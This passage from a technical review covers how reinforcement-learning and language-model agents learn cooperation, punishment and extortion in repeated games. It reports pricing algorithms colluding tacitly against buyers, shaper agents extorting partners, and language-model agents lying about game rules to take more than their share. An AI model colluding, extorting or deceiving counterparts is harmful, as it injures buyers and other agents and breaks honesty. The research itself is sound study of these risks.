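Only the top left setting falls below its threshold, and the algorithms never cooperated there. But they also cooperated 3 percent of the time or less in four settings where cooperation is an equilibrium. Above the threshold, their cooperation mostly rose with R and δ, as it did for people. (An earlier version of the study also tested GPT-3.5, whose cooperation rate did not respond to either.)

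People cooperated more than the algorithms in all twelve settings, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. If anything, the comparison favors the algorithms, because the human averages include the rounds in which people were still learning the game.

Some of the averages combine pairs that behaved very differently. At R = 40 and δ = 0.90, the standard deviation across pairs was 45 points, close to the maximum possible for an average of 39, so most pairs must have ended up cooperating either nearly always or almost never.

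The most striking gap is at R = 40 and δ = 0.75, where people cooperated in about 60 percent of rounds and the algorithms in 0.35 percent. Here δ is almost twice the threshold, and cooperation is not particularly risky. Consider a player who must choose between grim trigger and permanent defection without knowing which its partner will choose. If the partner plays grim trigger, grim trigger earns 160 in total and defection earns 125. If the partner always defects, grim trigger earns 87 and defection earns 100. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if the player thinks its partner has more than a 27 percent chance of choosing it. Game theorists call cooperation risk dominant when this figure is below 50 percent. The explanation for the gap therefore has to lie in how the algorithms learn.

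### How a pair learns to defect

Kasberger and colleagues start each Q-table entry at 6/(1 − δ) plus a random number between 0 and 1, so at δ = 0.75 the entries start between 24 and 25. If every entry is exactly 24, the first update changes the chosen action's entry to 0.85 × 24 + 0.15 × (payoff + 0.75 × 24). Defecting raises that entry to 30.6 if the partner cooperates and to 26.9 if the partner defects. Cooperating raises it to 29.1 if the partner cooperates and to 24.9 if the partner defects.

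In this early phase both agents move almost at random, so neither responds to the other's earlier moves. Defecting earns 37.5 a round on average, cooperating earns 26, and defection brings no later penalty. Each agent therefore learns to prefer defection in every state. If the phase lasted long enough, the value of defecting would settle at 37.5/0.25 = 150, and the value of cooperating once and then defecting would be 26 + 0.75 × 150 = 138.5.

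As exploration fades, both agents act on what they have learned and defect. The table shows one agent starting from those values, in the state after mutual defection. The example is idealised, and real runs are noisier.

| Round | Payoff | Value of defecting | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 150.0 | 138.5 |
| 1: both defect | 25 | 148.1 | 138.5 |
| 2: both defect | 25 | 146.3 | 138.5 |
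| 7: both defect | 25 | 138.3 | 138.5 |
| 8, if this agent cooperates alone | 12 | 138.3 | 136.4 |
| 8, if both cooperate | 40 | 138.3 | 140.6 |

The value of defecting falls because the partner no longer cooperates half the time, as it did before. After seven rounds it drops just below the value of cooperating, so the agent tries cooperation. If its partner is still defecting, the agent gets 12 points, the value of cooperating falls, and the agent goes back to defecting. Further failed attempts lower the value of cooperating below 100, the value of permanent mutual defection (25/0.25). After that, neither agent has a reason to try cooperating again.

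If both agents happen to switch to cooperating in the same round, each gets 40 and the value of cooperating rises. They will then cooperate again the next time both have defected. But after mutual cooperation, their Q-tables still favour defection, so the pair may end up alternating between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

### The strategies that pairs learn

Each table had only eight entries, so the researchers could read off each algorithm's complete strategy. The alternating pattern, which Kasberger and colleagues call win-shift, lose-shift, was common. A player using it cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. At R = 48, 56 percent of algorithms learned it when δ was 0.90 and 64 percent when δ was 0.95. Two players using it cooperate half the time, which is why overall cooperation fell from 66 to 60 percent as δ rose.

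Win-shift, lose-shift is never an equilibrium when both players use it. A player who defects when both are due to cooperate gets 50 instead of R, and the defection goes unpunished because both players would have defected in the next round anyway. At R = 48 the gain is only 2 points, so an agent can easily fail to learn that defecting is better. At R = 40 the gain is 10 points, and at most 9 percent of algorithms learned win-shift, lose-shift.

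Win-stay, lose-shift punishes defection. A player who defects once against it and then returns to the strategy gets 50 and then 25, instead of R twice. This deters defection if δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), which is 0.67 for R = 40 and 0.09 for R = 48. At R = 32 the threshold is 2.57, so no discount factor is high enough. Kasberger and colleagues describe the strategy as an equilibrium at R = 32 and δ = 0.95, but this appears to be a mistake, since a defector gets 50 + 0.95 × 25 = 73.75 over the two rounds and a cooperator gets 62.4. At R = 40, about 18 percent of algorithms learned win-stay, lose-shift when δ was 0.90 or 0.95.

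The researchers classified no algorithm as grim trigger in any of the twelve settings, partly because of how they counted. Some agents had grim trigger's rule in their Q-tables, to cooperate only after mutual cooperation, but were already defecting when training ended. The researchers counted these agents as "always defect" because they would never cooperate again. Random defections during exploration make it likely that an agent with this rule will be defecting by the end of training.

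People played quite differently from the Q-learners. In the four settings with R of at least 40 and δ of at least 0.90, the researchers estimated from people's moves that 83 to 95 percent of their strategies were variants of tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Nobody appeared to use either win-stay, lose-shift or win-shift, lose-shift.

### Exploration, learning rate and memory

The researchers also ran algorithms that explored for about fifty times as long. Their chance of making a random move fell to 1 percent only after about 440,000 rounds. The table shows cooperation rates in percent for the six settings where longer exploration made the most difference.

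| Setting | Short exploration | Long exploration | Long exploration, two rounds of memory | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 48, δ = 0.75 | 31 | 27 | 3 | 68 |
| R = 40, δ = 0.90 | 39 | 20 | 17 | 80 |
| R = 32, δ = 0.95 | 38 | 8 | 8 | 52 |
| R = 48, δ = 0.90 | 66 | 81 | 100 | 89 |
| R = 40, δ = 0.95 | 55 | 85 | 97 | 83 |
| R = 48, δ = 0.95 | 60 | 91 | 100 | 88 |

Longer exploration pushed the results towards the extremes, reducing cooperation in the first three settings and raising it in the last three. The algorithms cooperated more than people in two settings (both with δ = 0.95) when they had one round of memory, and in three settings when they had two.

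The strategies the agents learned help to explain the increase. As exploration grew longer, win-stay, lose-shift became the most common strategy where R and δ were high, and win-shift, lose-shift became rarer. An agent that explores for longer has more chances to discover that defecting against a win-shift, lose-shift partner earns a higher payoff. The decrease is harder to explain, but a long random phase may also give agents more time to learn that defection earns a higher payoff against a partner that moves at random.

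The learning rate mattered mainly at the low end of its range. In the four settings with high R and δ, about 70 percent of algorithms always defected at a learning rate of 0.05, compared with about 20 percent at the higher rates. With short exploration, each Q-table entry receives only about 20 updates from purely random moves. The starting value then still makes up 36 percent of the entry at a learning rate of 0.05, but only 4 percent at 0.15. The paper describes the effect at R = 40 and δ = 0.90 inconsistently. According to the main text, cooperation falls to about 20 percent when the learning rate rises to 0.25, but according to the appendix, it falls to 16 percent when the rate drops to 0.05. The strategy counts fit the appendix better.

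More memory had no consistent effect on cooperation. With short exploration, adding a third round of memory cut cooperation from 42 to 21 percent at R = 40 and δ = 0.90, perhaps because the agents had far more states to learn. With long exploration and high R and δ, extra memory increased cooperation.

### Changing partners

The people in these experiments met a new partner in every match, while the algorithms kept the same one throughout training. Kasberger and colleagues therefore also trained algorithms in groups of ten and reshuffled the pairs after each match. Cooperation stayed below 10 percent unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Win-shift, lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy.

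Restarting matches between the same two algorithms gave results similar to those of the main experiment, so restarting alone doesn't explain the change. The change could come from meeting different partners or from the longer training that ten learners need before they all settle down, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

### Pricing algorithms that punish price cuts

In the experiments described so far, cooperation harms nobody outside the game. Competing firms face a similar dilemma, in which cooperating means keeping prices high and defecting means undercutting, but their cooperation harms buyers, who pay more.

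Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two Q-learners set prices for competing firms. Each could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. The state was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each Q-table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. The discount factor was 0.95. The algorithms did not communicate and had no instructions to collude. Across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, they ended up earning 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn over competing firms. Profits fell at lower discount factors, as the theory of repeated games predicts. They also fell with more firms, though four firms still earned 56 percent of the extra profit.

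To find out what sustained these prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period. The rival lowered its price in response, and both prices then climbed back to their old level, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut reduced the first algorithm's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. When the cut was small, both prices fell below the initial cut price before they recovered. They argue that this further drop makes sense as punishment but would be hard to explain as a mechanical return to a resting point.

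They never observed grim trigger, and they too attribute its absence to exploration. The algorithms in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also learned a forgiving rule, which punishes a deviation for one period and then returns to cooperation. Win-stay, lose-shift treats a defector the same way in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Competition law typically targets explicit agreements between firms, and these algorithms never made one, so it matters whether they really punish each other or only appear to.

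### Real threats or accidents of training

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) explains that economists in this dispute call collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and "spurious" if the algorithms have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin, for example, attribute the high prices to imperfect exploration. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell to the competitive level when algorithms also updated the values of prices they had not chosen. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the disagreement comes from different methods of exploration, and maintain that algorithms which explore at random learn genuine collusion.

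The most thorough test so far is Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026). They trained 1,024 pairs in the same simulated market, switched learning off and examined the finished strategies. A forced price cut produced the same pattern as before and was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs. They nevertheless conclude that the algorithms have no real punishment mechanism, though some of their evidence is stronger than the rest.

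They first forced one algorithm to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. The rival's price fell in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, much as it does after a price cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a trigger strategy can react to any departure from the agreed prices, though it seems odd to punish a competitor for charging more.

They put more weight on a second finding. In 914 pairs, all 225 states eventually led back to the same price or cycle of prices. Such a pair would recover from any disturbance, so they don't regard its recovery as a sign of a punishment strategy. But a pair can recover from every state and still punish, as win-stay, lose-shift does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players using it return to mutual cooperation from every state within two rounds, and the strategy still deters defection if R and δ are high enough.

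Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated how much more each agent could earn by playing the best possible reply to its partner's fixed strategy. The average gain was 17.5 percent, and both agents were already playing a best reply in only one of the 1,024 pairs. Calvano and colleagues had classified about half of their pairs as in Nash equilibrium. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier test considered only single deviations, after which the agent returns to its old strategy, while theirs lets an agent keep deviating. When they trained five pairs with Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, the average gain fell to 10.4 percent but did not disappear, though five pairs are too few to give a precise figure.

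They also matched each trained agent with a grim trigger opponent that started out cooperating. Within four periods, 77 percent of the agents had undercut it and set off permanent punishment, so these agents had not learned to avoid punishment in general.

On this evidence, the learned reactions make a simple price cut unprofitable but would not stop a competitor that can plan several moves ahead. The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suggest that training can produce both strategies that deter defection and strategies that don't. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes defection enough to make it unprofitable when R and δ are high enough, while win-shift, lose-shift lets a profitable defection go unpunished. Longer exploration produced more strategies with effective punishment, so a short training run may not reliably show what algorithms would eventually learn. But win-shift, lose-shift persisted even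 when Kasberger and colleagues kept the algorithms exploring in at least 5 percent of rounds throughout training.

### Penalties for collusion

If the agents are colluding, a regulator wants to penalize cooperation rather than defection. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes several ways to do this. A designer could subtract a penalty from a learning algorithm's reward when it colludes. For language-model agents, the options include rejecting collusive outputs, closing communication channels, and removing access to shared memory or tools. An operator could also exclude an agent from the market temporarily, and increase any of these sanctions after repeated violations. *Institutional AI* (2026), which proposes public "governance graphs" for language-model agents in simulated markets, notes that algorithms blur the line between firms that agree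 to act alike and firms that do so independently. This makes it harder to establish what deserves a penalty.

Kasberger and colleagues' results indicate roughly how large a penalty would have to be to break up collusion. Suppose a fine reduces each agent's payoff by an average of 8 points whenever both cooperate, which lowers R from 40 to 32 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. In theory, agents with δ = 0.90 could still sustain cooperation through grim trigger unless the fine exceeded 12.5 of the 15 points that cooperation gains over mutual defection. But the algorithms' cooperation rate at that discount factor was 39 percent with R = 40 and only 9 percent with R = 32. With long exploration and δ = 0.95, the rates were 85 and 8 percent. A fine could therefore break up most collusion among these learners even while collusion remained an equilibrium.

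This assumes that the agents face the fine during training. An algorithm that has stopped learning will keep charging the same prices however large the fine is. Sanctions may also fail with language models. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports that agents running on the Grok model in a simulated town behaved no differently after being sanctioned.

Another option is to separate agents that trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired agents from different training runs and turned learning off, the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level fell by 80 percent. Calvano and colleagues had tried the same with learning on. Extra profit dropped from 85 percent of the cartel level to about 20 percent, but the new pairs learned to collude again, at a somewhat lower level, in less than a tenth of the original training time.

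## Deep reinforcement learners built to reciprocate

The Q-learners in the previous section chose between two moves or among 15 prices, so it was always clear what counted as defecting. In most settings, no single move counts as defecting. A driver who slows down may be making room or looking for a parking space, so a strategy like tit-for-tat has no clear cooperation or defection to copy.

Researchers study this problem in sequential social dilemmas, games in which cooperation and defection are patterns of behaviour over many steps. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) includes one called Wolfpack, in which two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are nearby when one catches it. The researchers trained agents under conditions that encouraged hunting together or alone, then treated the two sets of learned policies as "cooperate" and "defect". Some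 of the resulting payoff tables were Prisoner's Dilemmas.

A common test is Coins, a game in which a red and a blue player move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The players do best as a pair if each collects only its own colour. Deep reinforcement learning agents, which use a neural network to choose moves, learn to grab every coin when each trains on its own score.

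### Punishing just long enough

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, adapted tit-for-tat to such games by looking at how much the partner gained instead of which move it made. Their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), follows these steps:

1. Before the game, train two pairs of policies (rules for choosing a move in each situation). One pair maximises the players' combined score, and in the other each player maximises its own.
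2. Start the game with the cooperative policy.
3. Compare each of the partner's moves with the one the cooperative policy recommends. If they differ, simulate the game many times from both moves, with both players cooperating afterwards. The difference in the partner's average score is its gain from departing.
4. Keep a running total of these gains, and continue to cooperate while it is below a threshold.
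5. When the total passes the threshold, run more simulations to find how many steps of selfish play would cost the partner more than it gained, with some margin. Play selfishly for that long, reset the total to zero and return to cooperation.

Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that the partner does best to cooperate if it would lose more than d*/δ from a permanent end to cooperation, where d* is the most it can gain from a single departure. The proof assumes that the agent makes no errors and that the partner's best reply to punishment is to play selfishly too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, d* is 1 and the permanent loss is 1/(1 − δ), so the condition becomes δ > 0.5, essentially the grim trigger threshold. But the punishment can be much shorter. At δ = 0.8, the partner loses 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44 points from two rounds of mutual defection, more than the 1 it gained. With only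 one round, as in win-stay, lose-shift, it would lose just 0.8.

The table shows average total scores in Coins, from 1,000 games per pairing. The grim trigger agent switched permanently to selfish play after any move that differed from the cooperative policy.

| Strategy | Score against itself | Score against a selfish player | Cooperative partner's score | Selfish partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
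| Always cooperative | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |
| amTFT | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |

Only amTFT gives its partner a reason to cooperate (65 points against 32). Grim trigger does no better than selfish play because it treats harmless differences, such as taking another route to the same coin, as defection. But amTFT always returns to cooperation after a punishment, so a permanently selfish player can exploit it repeatedly.

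Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a new selfish agent against partners with fixed policies. It learned to grab every coin when its partner always cooperated or always acted selfishly, but it learned to cooperate with amTFT.

amTFT needs the partner's rewards to calculate the partner's gain. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement by having the agent apply its own value estimates with the roles swapped, which works only if both players face broadly the same game. They tested the method against PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0. Two PPO learners ended up defecting against each other. A version of the new agent that always cooperated earned 0.7 points a round while PPO earned 3.7. When the agent switched between cooperation and punishment,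 PPO learned to cooperate, and the two together earned 5.99 of a possible 6 points.

Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river and cleaning earns no reward. With PPO as the partner, the combined score averaged 16 with switching and 18 with unconditional cooperation, compared with 14 for two PPO learners. Those averages come from only five runs each and the spread was large, so the order is uncertain. That order would make sense if the agents' main problem was dividing up the work, which punishment does little to solve.

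### Anticipating the partner's next lesson

The programmer builds reciprocity into amTFT, whereas in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) wanted agents to learn it. Ordinary policy-gradient learners rarely do, because each treats the other as a fixed part of the environment. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained pairs of these learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a 5 percent chance of ending after each round. The pairs learned to cooperate reliably only when the researchers changed the payoffs so that cooperation was the dominant move.

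Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) assumes that the partner is about to learn as well. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, such as their probabilities of cooperating after each outcome, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected discounted payoffs. An ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes it to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

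Here Δθ₂ is the partner's next learning step and η sets its assumed size. The symbol ∇₂ stands for the gradient with respect to θ₂, which lists how much a small change in each of the partner's parameters would raise the quantity after it. Since the partner's step depends on θ₁, agent 1 can choose its policy partly for what the partner will learn from it. If the steps are small, the update is approximately

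θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁ + αη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The term α ∇₁V₁ is the ordinary policy-gradient update, with learning rate α. LOLA adds the rest. ∇₂V₁ measures how a change in the partner's policy would affect agent 1's payoff, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the partner's learning step. The raised T means the two are multiplied parameter by parameter and summed. The result is the direction agent 1 should move to make the partner learn something that benefits agent 1.

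A simplified Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0 shows why this leads to tit-for-tat. Agent 1 cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after it defects. The partner cooperates with probability y regardless of earlier moves. Agent 1's overall cooperation rate is x = py + q(1 − y), and in a very long match the average payoffs are V₁ = 1 + 2y − x and V₂ = 1 + 2x − y. Suppose p, q and y all start at 0.5.

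| Parameter | Ordinary gradient | LOLA's addition | Total if η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (cooperate after cooperation) | −0.5 | +4η | +1.5 |
| q (cooperate after defection) | −0.5 | −4η | −2.5 |

The ordinary gradient lowers both probabilities because cooperating reduces the payoff by one point and this partner never responds. The partner's gradient is 2(p − q) − 1, which starts at −1, so the partner also learns to defect.

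LOLA takes into account that raising p or lowering q makes cooperation more rewarding for its partner, so it learns to cooperate after cooperation and defect after defection, as tit-for-tat does. Once p − q exceeds 0.5, the partner's gradient turns positive and the partner learns to cooperate. This outcome depends on the assumed step size η, because below 0.125 the ordinary gradient would still push p down.

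Foerster and colleagues did 50 training runs with a discount factor of 0.96 and the same payoffs, each reduced by 3. With the 3 points added back, pairs of ordinary learners averaged 1.02 points a round and LOLA pairs averaged 1.94. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged 1.83.

"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" puts the probability of playing tit-for-tat at 81 percent for LOLA with exact gradients, 66 percent with sampled ones, and about 20 percent for ordinary learners. The last figure can't mean that a fifth of the ordinary pairs cooperated, because their average payoff was barely above that of mutual defection.

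They also paired the two learning rules with each other. The table gives the row agent's payoff, again with 3 points added.

| | Partner learns ordinarily | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary learner** | 1.01 | 1.46 |
| **LOLA** | 1.72 | 1.96 |

Each agent does better with LOLA whichever of these learning rules the other uses, and both do best if both use it, so the choice between rules is not itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. Against a LOLA partner, an agent that anticipated the partner's update earned 1.83, less than the 1.96 that plain LOLA earned.

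### What LOLA has to know

In most of these experiments, a LOLA agent could read its partner's parameters, which a real competitor would probably keep secret. In Coins, Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that estimated the parameters from their partner's moves. Of the coins that players took, about 80 percent were their own colour with direct access and 60 percent with estimates, while ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. Even with estimates, the agent needs to know its partner's payoffs and how the partner learns.

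The method is also impractical for large language models because its computational requirements grow with the square of the number of parameters, as Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) proposes influencing a compact description of the partner's beliefs instead of all its network weights.

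LOLA also assumes that its partner is an ordinary learner, so when two LOLA agents meet, each is wrong about the other. *COLA* (2022) describes them as "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. The COLA method looks for a pair of update rules that predict each other correctly. Stable Opponent Shaping, which *LOQA* (2024) summarises, instead blends LOLA with a more stable rule that has strong convergence guarantees.

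LOLA also looks only one learning step ahead. Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) treats the partner's whole course of learning as one long game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next match. The agent learns to play this game by trial and error, without a model of how the partner learns. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), M-FOS agents rediscovered Press and Dyson's extortion strategies.

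### When shaping becomes exploitation

Shaping can lead to extortion because a LOLA agent benefits when its partner cooperates, and cooperates itself only to bring that about. Even in the original experiments, LOLA earned more than an ordinary learner when the two played each other (1.72 against 1.46). Methods that look further ahead can make this gap much wider.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. As ordinary learners, both ended up defecting and earned 1 point a round each. The researchers then made one copy a shaper, which updated its weights only after its partner had learned from five matches of 20 rounds. The shaper earned 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.1. In games where the players' interests aligned better, the same method raised both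 players' scores.

Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, found something similar with DUOS, a neural network that adjusts an agent's policy after each match. Once trained, it uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. With Axelrod's payoffs, DUOS earned 3.96 points a round and the ordinary learner it played against earned 0.90. By the end, the learner was cooperating in 92.9 percent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 percent. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, the learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent. DUOS therefore kept its partner cooperating by changing its own policy over time.

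In both experiments the exploited learner earned less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Press and Dyson's extortioners, by contrast, leave a cooperative partner with more than 1 point.

Two copies of DUOS cooperated with each other in 93.4 percent of rounds, but training rewarded both copies with the average of their payoffs, which weakens this as evidence that selfish shapers cooperate. Different shaping methods often did badly against each other. When M-FOS played its successor SHAPER, M-FOS earned 1.42 points a round and SHAPER earned 1.35, while mutual cooperation would have earned each of them 3.

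### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, suggest how selfish shapers could come to cooperate. Playing against ordinary learners gives shapers a reason to try extortion instead of settling into mutual defection. When two extortioners then meet, each pressures the other into cooperating more.

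*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this process without a special shaping method. Its agents were small sequence models that chose each move from the full history of a 100-round match. They played half their matches against another learning agent and half against fixed strategies with random probabilities of cooperating. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had.

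These agents learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms the researchers tried. When the researchers removed the fixed strategies or told the agents whom they were facing, the agents ended up in mutual defection. Having to work out who the partner is seems to matter because it teaches an agent to adapt during the match, and others can shape an agent's behavior only if it adapts.

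Weis and colleagues then tested the steps separately. Agents trained only against fixed strategies learned to find a good reply within a match. New agents trained against a frozen copy of one of these agents learned to extort it. When two of the extortioners trained against each other, both moved towards cooperation. Two of Press and Dyson's fixed extortioners would have stayed at the payoff for mutual defection, but these agents could still learn that they could score higher by giving way. The evidence is fairly convincing for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the only game they tested.

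Shaping may not be necessary. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, studied populations of purely selfish learners. The populations converged on permanent defection when all the agents learned at the same rate, but approached generous tit-for-tat when the rates varied, because the slow learners kept reciprocating long enough for cooperation to take hold.

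### Training language models to reciprocate

Piche and colleagues trained several open-weight language models with standard reinforcement learning in three games, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. All of them became greedy, even those that had been fairly cooperative at first.

The researchers then tried Advantage Alignment, a shaping method that avoids LOLA's second derivatives, which *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) introduced for smaller networks. Standard policy-gradient training weights each action by its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the agent expected. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage in round t, A₁(t), with

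A₁(t) + βγ S₁(t) A₂(t).

S₁(t) is the discounted sum of agent 1's advantages in earlier rounds, A₂(t) is the partner's advantage in this round, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the effect. Suppose that βγ = 1, and that cooperating now gives agent 1 an advantage of −0.5 and its partner +1. If agent 1 has done well and S₁ = 2, the total is +1.5 and training reinforces cooperation. If it has done badly and S₁ = −2, the total is −2.5 and training discourages cooperation. The agent thus learns to help its partner when its own earlier rounds have gone well and to hurt it when they have gone badly.

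With Qwen 2.5 7B, this method earned 2.96 points a round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, compared with 1.0 without the extra term. The researchers also designed a harder game, Trust-and-Split, in which two players privately learn how much they value some coins, exchange messages and then propose a division. The table gives average points per round.

| Training | Each player's score with a copy | Score against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
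|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Combined reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the combined reward do best together but are easy to exploit. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment do somewhat less well together but are much harder to exploit.

Piche and colleagues also let new selfish agents learn against fixed partners, as Lerer and Peysakhovich had done with amTFT. Agents facing GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, learned to take more than their share, sometimes by lying about the rules that determined which player valued the coins more. Agents facing a partner trained with Advantage Alignment learned to cooperate.

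The method is not yet reliable. Two of eight training runs with Qwen ended in greedy play, and all three with Olmo 3 7B broke down. Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the original small-network result for the Prisoner's Dilemma in any of six runs, although they had to rebuild the code and choose the payoffs themselves. They closely reproduced LOLA's result.

Advantage Alignment also needs the partner's advantages, but only during training. A developer has these when training a model against copies of that model, but would not usually have them for a competitor's agent.

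## Reinforcement learners that can punish each other

The agents in the previous section could punish a defector only by playing selfishly. This works between two players, but in a larger group selfish play also hurts everyone who cooperated. With a separate punishment action, an agent can target one defector and keep cooperating with the rest.

### Adding a punishment action

A researcher who adds a punishment action has to decide how much the punisher gives up and how much the target loses. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), for example, the target loses 3 tokens for every token an agent spends on punishment. In some experiments the punisher also gets something back.

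Another choice is who may punish whom. In direct punishment, an agent punishes its own partner. In third-party punishment, an agent that took no part in the game punishes one of the players. Both are forms of peer punishment, in which ordinary agents decide whether to punish and lose some of their own reward when they do. In central punishment, a designated enforcer punishes on behalf of the whole group.

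Punishers also need to know who defected. With two players, an agent can often work out its partner's move from its own payoff, but in a large group it may notice only that its payoff is slightly lower than usual. Many experiments avoid this problem by showing agents the moves they are judging or marking offenders.

A learner treats punishment like any other action and uses it more often if doing so raises its own reward. But costly punishment lowers that reward immediately, while the benefit comes later and goes mostly to others.

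### The second-order free-rider problem

Suppose agents in a large population play the Prisoner's Dilemma with random partners, for payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. After each game, an agent may give up 1 point to take 3 from a partner who defected. One move in ten is a defection. The table shows average points per round.

| | Half the population punishes | A fifth of the population punishes |
|---|---|---|
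| **Cooperates and punishes defectors** | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| **Cooperates but never punishes** | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| **Defects and never punishes** | 1.3 | 2.2 |

A defector gains 1 point and loses 3 points times the share of punishers in the population, so defecting increases its score whenever that share is below a third. But a cooperator that never punishes, known as a second-order free rider, always scores 0.1 points more than one that does. Agents that learn from reward will therefore tend to stop punishing, and once punishers make up less than a third of the population, defection spreads.

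### Fines that go to the punisher

*Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) tries to solve this problem by making punishment profitable. Along with its own move, each agent chooses whether to penalise cooperation, defection or neither. If its partner makes the penalised move, the agent takes some of the partner's reward. The agent loses nothing if it guesses wrong.

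In the two-player games, the agents were Q-learners with no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not learn strategies like tit-for-tat. The payoffs in their Prisoner's Dilemma were 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5. Without fines, some of the 100 runs ended in mutual defection. With a fine of 2, the agents consistently cooperated after about 500 of the 4,000 rounds.

This is surprising, because these fines do not make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. If both agents cooperate and penalise defection, each earns 1 point, but either could earn 3 by penalising cooperation instead. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each agent cooperates half the time and penalises cooperation three-eighths of the time. Schmid and colleagues suggest that the learners may settle on cooperation because they explore less and less.

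In another experiment, agents played in groups of 32, 64 and 128. Each agent could contribute to a common pot, which was doubled and shared equally among the group. In every round, the agents formed random pairs and could fine their partners. Cooperation exceeded 90 percent at all three group sizes when fines were allowed, but was low and unstable without them. Larger fines produced more cooperation.

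With 64 agents and a fine of 160, about 50 agents ended up cooperating and penalising defection. About ten cooperated but penalised cooperation, and about four defected and penalised cooperation. Since about 60 of the 64 agents cooperated, an agent that penalised cooperation could collect the fine in about 15 of every 16 rounds, while the majority collected almost nothing. Cooperation here seems to depend on most agents failing to discover a more profitable strategy, as with the pricing algorithms that never learned to undercut each other profitably.

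In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested the method in more complex games, with five runs each. In three of the four games, the agents neglected the game's own rewards and did worse than ordinary learners.

### Marking the offenders

Schmid and colleagues' agents could profit from fining cooperators because the game did not distinguish between just and unjust fines. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had already tried a game that does. Eight agents at a time collect berries of 24 colours, each worth 4 points. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent starts getting only 1 point per berry. When there is a rule against eating this berry, the other agents also see an agent that eats it change colour, but that agent cannot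 see the change itself.

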